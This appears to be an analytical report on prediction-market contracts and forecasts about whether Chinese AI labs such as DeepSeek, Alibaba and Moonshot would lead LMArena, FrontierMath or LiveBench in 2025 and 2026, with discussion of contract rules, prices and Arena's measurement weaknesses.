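The 20% Manifold price had been hard to reconcile with the RAND forecast. RAND's forecasters gave only a 24% to 30% chance to an outcome that was easier to reach, since they were considering a whole year rather than a few weeks, and a model as good as o3 would almost certainly have entered Arena's top three once the public could use it. Manifold's conditions were looser in one respect, because a single announced test result was enough and the model did not have to be public. Even so, the RAND forecast was probably too low or the Manifold price too high, and perhaps both, although a price set by 15 people betting play money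 is a weak benchmark.

### Why both answers were right

The two questions compared R1 with different rivals. Arena ranks publicly available models, so in January R1 was competing with o1 and Google's Gemini models. The Manifold market compared it with o3, which OpenAI had shown but not released. R1 was about as good as o1 on most of the tests in the table, which was enough for third place among public models but left it far behind the best results any company had announced.

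Someone who expected Chinese labs to follow OpenAI's reasoning models by four to six months could have predicted both that DeepSeek would roughly match o1 and that no Chinese developer would match o3 in time. OpenAI previewed o1 in September, and DeepSeek roughly matched the finished model about four months later. A Chinese developer would have had about six weeks to match o3.

Users' votes also tend to show smaller differences between models than hard tests do. In Arena's May table, o3 scored 1,409 and R1 scored 1,355. By Arena's formula, users would prefer o3's answer about 58% of the time, which is a clear lead but much smaller than the gap on Codeforces. Either model can answer many everyday requests well. The comparison is not exact, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April differed from the one it had tested in December.

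### Polymarket gives DeepSeek its own line

Polymarket was already running a monthly market on which company would have the top model. On 3 January 2025, Mousterou (2025) recorded 83% for Google's Gemini, 13% for ChatGPT and 2% for "Other". The remaining named models were Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama. No Chinese lab was listed separately. They all fell under "Other" with every other unlisted company, so traders gave them at most 2% combined. Mousterou remarked that "Other" might include Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi, which would "probably" be the future leaders.

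The contract depended on which model had the highest score at noon Eastern Time on 31 January. Struct's *Will another model be the top AI model on January 31* shows about $291,000 in trading by 1,020 traders, with the last Yes trades at 0.1 cents. R1 ranked third, which paid nothing because the contract paid only for first place.

The January rules did not specify a style control setting. R1 shared first place in the adjusted table a week before the deadline, so the omission could have caused a dispute. The February rules, in Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on February 28*, require the setting to be off. Polymarket may have added this requirement because of R1, though the change would have been sensible anyway.

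DeepSeek also became a named outcome in February. The first archived price in Polyguana's *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28?* is 5 cents, and the price chart begins on 30 January. That was more than the whole "Other" category had fetched at the start of that month, but it still implied odds of about 19 to 1 against. By the day before the deadline, the price had fallen to 0.2 cents, and xAI won. Traders exchanged about $703,000 on the DeepSeek contract, more than twice as much as on "another model" in January.

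Other contracts followed R1 more directly. Struct's *Will DeepSeek be 1 model before April* covered the period from 23 January, the day R1 placed third, to 31 March, and drew $88,000 in trading. Struct's *Will DeepSeek be 1 model before July* extended the period to 30 June and drew $90,000. Both would have resolved yes if DeepSeek had ranked first at any time in the period, but it never did. Struct's *o3 mini better than DeepSeek before March* paid out if o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, outscored every DeepSeek model.

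R1 therefore gave traders many more ways to bet on a Chinese lab, but they still did not expect one to lead soon. Metaculus forecasters also doubted that a Chinese model would meet the easier condition of outscoring OpenAI's models. On 12 March, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) was 26.1% for the end of that month, based on 32 forecasters. The question resolved No, as did Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all xAI*.

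## The rest of 2025: monthly best-model contests and a mathematics benchmark

Polymarket continued to offer contests on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. xAI had won in February, and Google won in August, October and December. No Chinese company won a contest that year. According to the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, Chinese models had reached the top five of Arena's overall table by mid-2026, but none had taken and held first place.

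### More Chinese companies on the list

Each contest was a group of Yes-or-No contracts, one for each company. In Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner is the company that owns the model with the highest Arena score in the text table, with style control off, at noon Eastern Time on 31 August. Ties go to the company whose name comes first alphabetically.

Only one contract in the group can pay out, so the Yes prices should add up to about $1. If Google's contract costs 80 cents, the other companies' contracts should cost about 20 cents combined. The price of a Chinese lab's contract therefore depended heavily on how secure the leader's position looked, as well as on the lab's own progress.

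Polymarket listed more Chinese companies as the year went on. In January none had its own contract, but by August DeepSeek and Alibaba did. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* lists twelve companies, five of them Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). The October group had ten spare contracts, labelled "Company A" to "Company J", which presumably let Polymarket add newcomers during the month.

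The Chinese companies' contracts all ended at zero. The table shows how much money changed hands on them. The August figures for single companies come from Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*, and the December figures come from Accrue's copy of a separate contest with style control on. A dash means there is no figure for that company.

| Contest | Style control | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot | Z.ai | Google (winner) | Whole contest |
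|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Off | $852,000 | $458,000 | – | – | $1.3 million | $7.5 million |
| October | Off | $237,000 | $645,000 | $270,000 | $230,000 | $417,000 | $4.7 million |
| December | On | $266,000 | $196,000 | $388,000 | $425,000 | $147,000 | $2.4 million |

DeepSeek's share of the trading fell from 11% in August to 5% in October, while Alibaba's rose from 6% to 14%. In December Z.ai and Moonshot each drew more trading than DeepSeek, Alibaba or Google. These figures include purchases of No as well as Yes, so they don't show that anyone expected a Chinese company to win.

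### GPT-5 and the style setting

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Worth Knowing*, part of a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that its high-reasoning version ranked first in every category on LMArena. Yet Google's chances in the August best-model market rose from about 25% to about 80% when GPT-5 came out, even though Google had released nothing better.

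The style setting explains the discrepancy. CSET's result presumably came from the default table, which adjusts for length and formatting, but the contract used the table without this adjustment. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,471 points in the unadjusted table and GPT-5 had 1,462. By Arena's formula, a nine-point lead means that users would prefer Gemini's answer about 51% of the time. Some of that preference probably came from how Gemini presented its answers, because GPT-5 led in the table that adjusts for style.

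Before GPT-5's release, many traders expected it to lead. After it entered the unadjusted table in second place, Google's existing model became the favourite again. Google's price stayed below 100% because GPT-5's score could still rise, or another company could release a stronger model, in the remaining three weeks.

The Hacker News discussion was about a blog post whose writer misread Google's high odds as a sign that traders expected the company to announce Gemini 3 in August. A commenter pointed out that Gemini 2.5 already led on the measure that decided the contract. The writer, who had read the contract's rules and quoted them in full, replied that GPT-5 was surely ahead without style control too. The two scores showed that it was not, and the writer changed the post.

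The setting also determined who made money. A trader who put $100 on Google at 25 cents received 400 shares, which paid $400 when Google won. At 80 cents, the same $100 bought 125 shares, which paid $125. Accrue lists a holder who bought about 1,342 Yes shares in OpenAI at 52 cents each, for about $698. Those shares were worth nothing at settlement, but they would have paid about $1,342 if the contract had specified style control on and GPT-5 had kept its lead in that table until 31 August.

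The contest attracted 3,467 comments, while October's attracted 130. By the following month Polymarket was also running a version that used the adjusted scores, which is preserved in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*.

The style control setting could also have mattered for a Chinese lab, since R1 ranked higher in January with it on than with it off. By the end of the year the setting no longer affected the winner, because Google led both tables.

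### A Chinese model at number one by the end of 2025

One Polymarket contract was directly about China. According to Struct, it paid out if a model owned by any Chinese company had the highest Arena score, or tied for it, at any point up to 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 31 December 2025. Because it covered every Chinese company and any time before the deadline, it was easier to satisfy than a monthly contract on a single lab.

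Kubinec (2025) writes in *Prediction markets* that the odds of a Chinese model taking first place passed 40% after R1's release and were around 2% in late December. Kubinec does not name the platform, but the description fits this contract.

The 40% looks high next to DeepSeek's February contract, which opened at about 5 cents. In fact the two prices are close to consistent. Suppose a Chinese model has the same chance of taking the lead in each of the 11 months from February to December, and call that chance *m*. The chance that it happens at least once is

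1 − (1 − m)^11

If *m* is 5%, this comes to 43%. Odds of 40% imply a monthly chance of about 4.5%. The comparison is rough, since the February contract covered only DeepSeek and checked the table once, and a lab that is far behind in one month will probably be behind in the next. But traders could pay 40 cents for a contract on a Chinese lead within the year without expecting that lead soon.

The same calculation explains most of the later fall. With a constant monthly chance of 4.5%, the odds would have been about 24% with six months left, 4.5% with one month left, and between 1% and 2% with ten days left. The approaching deadline alone would therefore have brought the odds down to about 2%. Kubinec presents the drop to that level as one of several examples of changing opinion about the AI race, and opinion may well have changed too, particularly after strong American releases.

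Unlike the rules for the monthly contests, these rules didn't specify the style setting or which of LMArena's tables to use. When a Baidu model led one of the smaller text tables on 21 December, someone holding Yes could have argued that the contract had been met. R1's shared first place in January would have been a weaker argument, because it was a tie in rank and the contract referred to scores. Traders evidently took the rules to mean the main table. The last Yes trades were at 0.1 cents, and the contract resolved No.

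The contract drew about $338,000 from 893 traders. Polymarket's main contest on which company would lead at the end of the year drew about 90 times as much.

### The year-end contests

The main contest had nine contracts and $31.1 million in trading, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*. Three were on Chinese companies, with $4.1 million traded on Tencent, $2.4 million on Alibaba and $2.1 million on DeepSeek. Moonshot and Z.ai, which had been in the October contest, were not included. Shortly before settlement, Google was at 99.9% and every other company was at 0.1%. Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?* lists the Tencent result as No.

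Google also won Polymarket's December contest for the second-best model, as Accrue's *Will OpenAI have the second best AI model* shows. The two best-scoring models therefore seem to have been Google's. A Chinese developer would have had to overtake both to win the main contest.

Kalshi had opened its own year-end market in November 2024, and OpenAI was the early favourite. According to Kubinec, xAI then climbed to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, before falling behind Google. Google's chances rose gradually and passed 91% soon after it released Gemini 3. Kubinec mentions no Chinese company.

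Traders ranked the companies similarly in the Manifold market that followed Kalshi's rules but split ties evenly. On 14 December Mantic recorded 82% for Google, 12% for OpenAI, 3% for xAI and 1% for Alibaba's Qwen, with 166 traders. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had no separate entries and shared the 1% for "Other" with every remaining company, so traders gave the Chinese labs at most about 2% combined.

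Traders' remaining uncertainty was mostly about OpenAI. One noted that OpenAI was about to release a new model and had a 17% chance on Kalshi. Another had argued earlier that Google and OpenAI were so close that the result would depend on which released a model closest to 31 December. This trader favoured Google because it released models slightly more often and seemed to care more about the leaderboard. If this was right, a Chinese lab could win only if it had a better model than both companies and neither responded before the deadline. Google led at the end of the year with style control on and off, so the market should have paid out on Gemini.

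The odds were very different when the question excluded closed models. Manifold's *What organization will have the top OPEN model on the Text leaderboard* covered only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 30 October Alibaba was at 42% and Moonshot and DeepSeek were at 15% each, for a total of 72%. The total for Chinese labs was probably higher, because the remaining 29% (the figures are rounded) was for "Other", which included Z.ai as well as Western developers such as Meta, Mistral and Nvidia.

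Both Manifold markets used LMArena's table at the end of December. In October, Alibaba had a 42% chance of having the best open model, while in December it had a 1% chance of having the best model of any kind. The two estimates are six weeks apart, and Google released Gemini 3 between them, but most of the difference comes from the first market's exclusion of closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

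The open-weight market also handled style and ties differently. It used the page's default order, with style control on. If two models shared a rank, the one with the higher score won, then the one with more votes, and finally the one released earlier. Polymarket's alphabetical tiebreak depended only on the company's name.

### Beating o3 on FrontierMath

The remaining market, Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math*, was based on a mathematics benchmark rather than users' votes. Chinese developers had until the end of 2025 to beat o3's 25.2% on FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored around 2%.

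This market required a Chinese company, university or government body to report a higher score and Epoch AI to verify it independently, whereas Manifold's earlier market on matching o3 accepted a developer's word alone. The model could use any amount of computation, could specialise in mathematics, and did not have to be public. The threshold would stay at 25.2% even if o3 later did better.

A capable model could still fail to produce a Yes. The rules said that if people learned only after 2025 that a Chinese model could beat the score, the market would resolve No. The chance of Yes was therefore a product of two probabilities:

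P(Yes) = P(a capable model exists) × P(Epoch AI confirms its score in time, if one exists)

Traders disagreed mainly about the second. In January one of them, nathanwei, bought No and asked why Epoch AI would share its problems with Chinese companies. nathanwei argued that relations between China and the United States were poor and likely to get worse, and that Epoch AI might fear the problems would leak. Another trader agreed that this was the most plausible way for the market to resolve No, but thought it very likely that a Chinese model capable of beating o3 would exist before 2026. An early copy from Manifold records this trader's open order to buy Yes at 46%, so the price was probably at or near that level. If a capable model had a 90% chance of existing, a price of 46% would imply about a 51% chance that Epoch AI would test it and confirm the result.

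If DeepSeek published a model's weights, Epoch AI could get around the problem by running the test itself, without sending the questions to anyone. The trader AdamK saw no reason why Epoch AI wouldn't do this. Fay42, who had been betting on No, replied that a run like o3's might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which Epoch AI would have to be willing to pay. Another comment asked Epoch AI's staff to commit to testing the best open-weight model every quarter.

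The same two traders also disagreed about whether DeepSeek could build such a model in time. AdamK thought that the step from o1 to o3 had required little extra computation, and that DeepSeek could probably beat o3's score without buying more chips. Fay42 guessed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and that OpenAI had used about 20,000 chips for a month or more to train o3. On those numbers, DeepSeek might already have had enough. But Fay42 doubted AdamK's expectation that within a year DeepSeek could put 10 to 100 times as much computation into reinforcement learning as o3 had used. The extra training mattered because it could let a model reach o3's score with less computation when answering questions, which would also make the test cheaper.

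On 12 July, Manifold showed 23%, with 85 traders. The fall from 46% in mid-January is roughly what the passage of time alone would produce. If a qualifying result had been equally likely in every remaining month, the probability would have dropped to about 26% by 12 July without any bad news for Chinese developers.

By 14 December the price was 15%, with 108 traders. The same calculation gives about 3% with 17 days left, so traders must have thought a late result much more likely than the January price implied. One possible reason is DeepSeek's new mathematics model, DeepSeek Math V2, which a commenter said they needed to check. Another trader bought 750 mana of No, predicting that Epoch AI would not test the model and that it would do badly if tested. Some of the 15% may also reflect the small reward for correcting the price, since a trader who bought No at 85% would make at most 18% in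 play money.

No Chinese model appears to have received a verified score above 25.2% before the deadline, so the rules required a No resolution. A separate Manifold market on whether a company from outside the United States and Britain would have developed the model with the highest FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 resolved No. Having the highest score is harder than beating o3's year-old score, so that result doesn't settle whether a Chinese model could have passed 25.2% if Epoch AI had tested it in time.

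## 2026: contracts on a Chinese model at number one

Polymarket's contract on a Chinese model leading Arena in 2025 resolved No. For 2026, Polymarket offered two contracts on the same event, with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, and Kalshi offered one for the calendar year. By the end of November, no Chinese model had led Arena's overall text table. In July, however, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on WebDev, a separate Arena table for building websites, and the State of AI Report counted this as a Chinese lab overtaking its American rivals.

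### The three contracts compared

Accrue has the terms of Polymarket's June contract, Struct has those of its December contract, and Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* has the terms of Kalshi's contract.

| | Polymarket, June | Polymarket, December | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Highest Arena score | Highest Arena score | First place in the "Rank" column |
| Result of a tie for first | Yes | No | No, unless all the tied models are Chinese |
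| Period | Up to 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 June 2026 | From the market's creation to 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 31 December 2026 | Before 1 January 2027 |
| Table | Not named | Overall text table | Not named |
| Style control | Not specified | Off | Off |
| Who counts as Chinese | Any "Chinese company" | Eleven named companies and others like them | Any "Chinese LLM" |

Suppose an Alibaba model and a Google model both had 1,527 points, the leader's score in late November. The June contract would have paid out on Yes, but the December contract would not. Tied models no longer share a rank, so Kalshi's result would depend on which model Arena listed first, and its contract would presumably pay out if that was Alibaba's.

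The December contract requires one model to be strictly ahead of all others. Read literally, it would not pay if two Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, tied for the highest score, even though a Chinese company would have the best model. Kalshi's rules make an exception for this case.

Kalshi also requires the model to be first "alone", which used to be much harder. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* has a nearly identical contract for 2025, in which Yes cost 3 cents late that year. That contract used a column called "Rank (UB)", for upper bound, in which models with overlapping intervals could share first place. By that method, even Google would not have been alone at the top on 29 November 2026. Its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527, plus or minus 10, so its lower limit of 1,517 was just below the upper limit of Meta's Muse Wonder, 1,518. The present rank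 column puts Gemini 4 Carbon alone in first place. A Chinese model with the same lead would therefore satisfy the 2026 contract, though it would not have satisfied the 2025 one.

Kalshi also bars Arena's employees and anyone with material non-public information from trading. Arena gives developers private scores for unreleased models, so a few people may know before the public that a Chinese model is about to take the lead.

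Only the December contract specifies the overall text table. If Kimi K3 had come out three weeks earlier, someone holding Yes in the June contract could have claimed payment based on its first place on WebDev. Kalshi's terms don't specify a table either, but they require checking the result with the "Remove Style Control" switch, which suggests the text table.

### Prices before the June deadline

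On 18 May, Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket's prices, listed Yes at 2 cents in the June contract and 8 cents in the December contract. The two prices were consistent with each other. If the chance is the same every month, 8% over the seven and a half months to the end of the year is about 1.1% a month, or about 1.6% by 30 June. But nobody had traded either contract in the previous 24 hours.

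By 3 June, the December contract had risen to 12%, according to ClearMarket, and Kalshi's contract was also at 12% early that month. Struct's copy of the December contract shows Yes at 6 to 7 cents. It must date from later in June, because total trading had grown from $22,000 to $25,000 and Polymarket's market on the best model at the end of June was still open. The price had roughly halved on about $3,000 of trading. The approaching deadline would explain at most a cent or two of the fall.

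The June contract had attracted $250,000 by early June, about ten times as much as the December one, but only $72 in the previous 24 hours. Traders were more interested in which American company would lead. They exchanged $1.9 million on Anthropic alone in the end-of-June contest, and Struct's copy of that contest lists Anthropic's chance of winning as 88%.

According to State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, no Chinese model had reached first place by mid-2026, so the June contract had to resolve No under its rules.

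The suspension of Anthropic's strongest public model in June could have helped a Chinese lab. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, but US export controls forced the company to suspend it three days later, and it returned on 1 July. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on another Kalshi contract, describes the suspension. But Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 was still available, and in mid-July it scored 1,504, three points below Fable 5 and well above every Chinese model.

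### Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max

Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, surprised the American technology industry with Kimi K3 on 17 July. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told the magazine that the model might be the biggest release of the year.

By that Sunday the model was first on WebDev and ninth in the overall text table, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its overall score was 1,486, plus or minus 11, 21 points below Fable 5's. It already had 3,024 votes in that table, so a release can affect a contract within days.

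Kimi K3 soon lost its WebDev lead. By 2 August, IT之家 listed Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 first with 1,705 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 second with 1,676. Kimi K3 was still 46 points ahead of the overall leader, Fable 5, at this commercially important task. By Arena's formula, users would prefer Kimi K3's websites to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. In the overall table, Kimi K3 was 24 points behind Fable 5, and users would prefer its answers about 47% of the time.

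Alibaba came closer to the overall lead when its Qwen 3.8 Max entered the ranking the same week, in fifth place with 1,496 points, 13 fewer than Fable 5. The table below shows the best Chinese model in the overall ranking from July to November. The last column gives the share of votes the leader would win against that model.

| Week ending | Leader | Best Chinese model | Rank | Gap | Leader's win rate |
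|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 | Kimi K3, 1,486 | 9th | 21 | 53% |
| 2 August | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 1,496 | 5th | 13 | 52% |
| 6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 | Kimi K3, 1,489 | 12th | 18 | 53% |
| 15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 | Kimi K3, 1,487 | 20th | 39 | 56% |
| 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 22nd | 39 | 56% |
| 29 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 22nd | 39 | 56% |

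Qwen 3.8 Max's first score came from 3,327 votes and had an interval of 1,486 to 1,506, which overlapped Fable 5's interval of 1,503 to 1,515. Because no model's interval lay entirely above Qwen's, the old "Rank (UB)" column would have given Qwen a share of first place. None of the three contracts would have paid out for that tie, because Polymarket's used the scores and Kalshi's required a model to be first alone.

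The overlap also makes the race look closer than it was. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the scores is

√(10² + 6²) ≈ 11.7 points

The actual difference was 13 points, so Fable 5 was very probably the stronger model. Later votes support this. By 6 September, Qwen 3.8 Max was in 22nd place with 1,480 points, according to IT之家. By late November, the model had more than 41,000 votes and a score of 1,484, plus or minus 4, so its first score had been about 12 points too high.

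A score like that can decide an any-time contract. Suppose a new Chinese model is really 10 points weaker than the leader, and each score has a margin of 10 points. The margin on the difference is then about 14 points, and the weaker model will show the higher score about 8% of the time. If that happens on even one day before the deadline, the December contract pays, even if later votes return the model to second place. The same error can affect a snapshot contract only if the model enters the table shortly before the check.

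IT之家 does not state whether its tables use style control. Its scores for the top two models on 22 November match Arena's main text table, so it probably copies the site's default view. According to Accrue, that view had style control on in December 2025. Both contracts that run to the end of 2026 use the table with style control off, so the ranks above are only a guide to how the contracts stand.

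The difference could have mattered most in early August, when the gap was 13 points. A year earlier, the same setting had determined whether Google or OpenAI ranked first. But a Chinese model seems unlikely to have led the unadjusted table that week. The State of AI Report needed this kind of result when it graded its forecasts in October, and it relied on WebDev instead.

### Why one forecaster recorded a hit

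In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard" within a year. It gave as examples LMArena and Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by their test results. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this prediction a hit because Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on WebDev, but adds that this was a lead on one task leaderboard and that Moonshot did not have the best model overall.

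The December contract, on which Yes sold for 12 cents in June, was still open. It could not pay out on the same result because its rules specify the overall text table, where Kimi K3 was ninth. Someone who read only the word "hit" might reasonably assume that a bet on a Chinese model at number one had been won.

The prediction's wording allows a hit. Arena publishes WebDev as a separate leaderboard, and many developers choose models for web development. But the grade is hard to reconcile with the standard that the State of AI Report set in the middle of the year, before the result. It said that a "narrow subtask win does not clear the bar", and that a qualifying lead should cover broad capability and survive routine leaderboard updates. Kimi K3 led only in web development, and Claude Opus 5 had ended that lead by 2 August.

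Counting any Arena table is also a problem because Baidu's model led one of the smaller text tables in December 2025, with 179 votes. By that standard, the prediction had arguably come true seven months before Kimi K3.

A grade of "partial", between a hit and a miss, would have fitted better. It would have lowered the forecaster's record only slightly, from 33 hits in 69 graded predictions (48%) to 32 (46%). Still, the hit gives a misleading picture of the frontier in 2026. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic ahead on Artificial Analysis's index and Google ahead on Arena.

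### A coding contract without Moonshot

A coding benchmark might have been a better bet for someone who expected a Chinese lead, because of Kimi K3's strength in programming. Kalshi offered a contract on which company's model would have the highest Coding Average on LiveBench at 10 am Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a set of tests whose organisers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't rely on memorised answers. The Coding Average combines scores for writing new code and completing existing code.

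On 27 August, 商傳媒 reported the following scores:

| Model | Company | Place | Coding Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1st | 85.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 2nd | 83.94 |
| Smaug-Agentic | Abacus.AI | 5th | 82.47 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 9th | 81.45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 16th | 78.89 |

Kalshi listed nine companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, but nobody was bidding for Yes on any of those three. Moonshot appears to have had no contract, although its Kimi K3 was ahead of Google's best model. Abacus.AI, an American company that had made Smaug-Agentic by training Kimi K3 further, also appears to have had none. If an unlisted company finishes first, Yes pays nothing on all nine contracts.

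A panel of eight experts gave an unlisted company a 9.5% chance of winning. If they were right, fair prices for Yes on the nine listed companies would total 90.5 cents instead of the usual $1, and someone who paid $1 for one share of each would expect to lose 9.5 cents. The experts thought a new open-source model in the last quarter could raise the chance of an unlisted winner, which would lower the value of every listed company's contract.

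A trader who expected Moonshot to win could not bet on it directly. The nearest alternative was to buy No on Anthropic, the favourite. Bids for Anthropic were close to 60 cents, so a No share cost roughly 40 cents and would pay $1 if any other company won, listed or not. But most of the chance of a payout came from OpenAI, which the panel gave a 36.7% chance of winning, slightly more than Anthropic's 35.0%.

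The missing contract also makes the Chinese prices easy to misread. Nobody bid even a cent or so on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, but that gives no information about Moonshot, which had the best Chinese model the report mentions. Smaug-Agentic raises a further difficulty, because a model built on Chinese weights could finish first and count as an American win. Polymarket's December contract also goes by ownership. Kalshi's contract on Arena refers to "a Chinese LLM", which leaves it open to argument whether such a model would count.

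### From September to December

Chinese models fell in the overall table in the autumn because American companies released stronger models. Between 19 July and 29 November, Kimi K3's score rose by two points while the top score rose by 20, widening the gap from 21 points to 39. Fable 5's score went from 1,507 to 1,504 over the same period, so the scale had barely shifted.

Kimi K3's fall from ninth place to 22nd overstates its decline, because the ranking lists several versions of the same company's models separately. In the table IT之家 published for 29 November, versions of Anthropic's Claude held six of the top ten places, Google models held three and a Meta model held one. The gap in points is a better measure, though it had also nearly doubled.

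The change was larger on WebDev. IT之家 recorded that Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered that table in ninth place in the week ending 22 November. A week later it had 1,752 points, 70 fewer than the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which would win about 60% of votes between the two. Kimi K3 had been 29 points behind the leader in early August, but by late November it was 23rd.

Traders had stopped giving Chinese companies much chance in the monthly contests. On 13 October, 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported Polymarket's odds of having the best model at the end of that month as 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI. That left about 3% for all other companies combined, including the Chinese ones. Even for Meta, a large American company, releasing a strong new model, Muse Wonder, had raised the odds by only two percentage points, from about 1.5%.

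Google's lead then grew. Gemini 4 Carbon entered the table in first place in the week ending 15 November, with 1,526 points, according to IT之家.

The dated prices for the December contract and Kalshi's contract are from May and June, before Kimi K3 came out, so they are a poor guide to the current position. None of the weekly overall tables above would have settled either contract as Yes. In early December, both contracts had about four weeks left.

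To win the December contract, a Chinese model would need at least 1,528 points, 40 more than Kimi K3 had, if Gemini 4 Carbon's score stayed the same and the unadjusted table looked similar. Kimi K3 scored 11 points more than the best earlier Chinese model when it arrived in July, and Qwen 3.8 Max's inflated first score was 11 points above Kimi K3's. A single release would have to make a gain nearly four times as large as either of these. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 1,483 points in late November, five fewer than Kimi K3.

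Qwen4 Max is harder to rule out. IT之家 did not list it in the overall top 30 on 29 November, either because it had too few votes there or its score was too low. On WebDev it was only 17 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader. But in July Kimi K3 beat the overall leader on WebDev and was still 21 points behind it in the overall table, which settles the contracts.

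## What the leaderboards and gap estimates measure

Most of the contracts use first place on Arena as the measure of AI leadership. Researchers who try to measure the frontier more directly combine the results of many tests, and they often find a different leader. Google won Polymarket's best-model contest in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, scores 150.0. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three and a half months behind. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text table, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index.

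A Chinese model could win a contract in the same way, by pleasing voters while trailing on harder tests.

### Arena as a stand-in for the frontier

Arena has advantages for settling a bet. Anyone can look up the table, it changes as new votes arrive, and two people who read it at the same time will see the same leader. Its questions come from users, so developers can't train a model on a fixed list of answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticise the site at length but agree that it filled a gap left by multiple-choice tests, which didn't reflect the open-ended ways people were using AI.

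Conventional tests also have faults. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used tests. The share ranged from 2% in one mathematics test to 42% in another.

Arena's main weakness is that its votes record which answer users preferred, and few users can check a difficult proof, though most can tell whether an email reads well. In July 2026, for example, Arena's formula gave the overall leader only a 53% chance of beating Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a vote. But Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

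Another weakness of Arena is that it excludes unreleased models. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A Chinese lab could therefore lead the table while an American company was using a much stronger model internally. Most of the other measures below have the same weakness, since evaluators can test only the models they have access to.

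### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues examined about two million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025. They saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

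Every score contains some luck, so if a developer tests several equally good versions of a model, the highest score will probably be above their true strength. If each score has a margin of error of 10 points, which is typical for a new model near the top, the highest-scoring of 10 equally good versions would score about 8 points too high on average. That is slightly more than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the second-placed model in November 2026.

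The researchers also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one of their models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference was well within chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper's simulations are less convincing as estimates of the effect's size. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures depend on how much the versions differ in strength. A developer that finds and releases a version users really do prefer has earned its higher score, at least as a measure of preference. If Arena then collects new votes on the released model, the part of the gain that came from luck should disappear.

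The unequal access to data is harder to defend. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from Arena's contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This is partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

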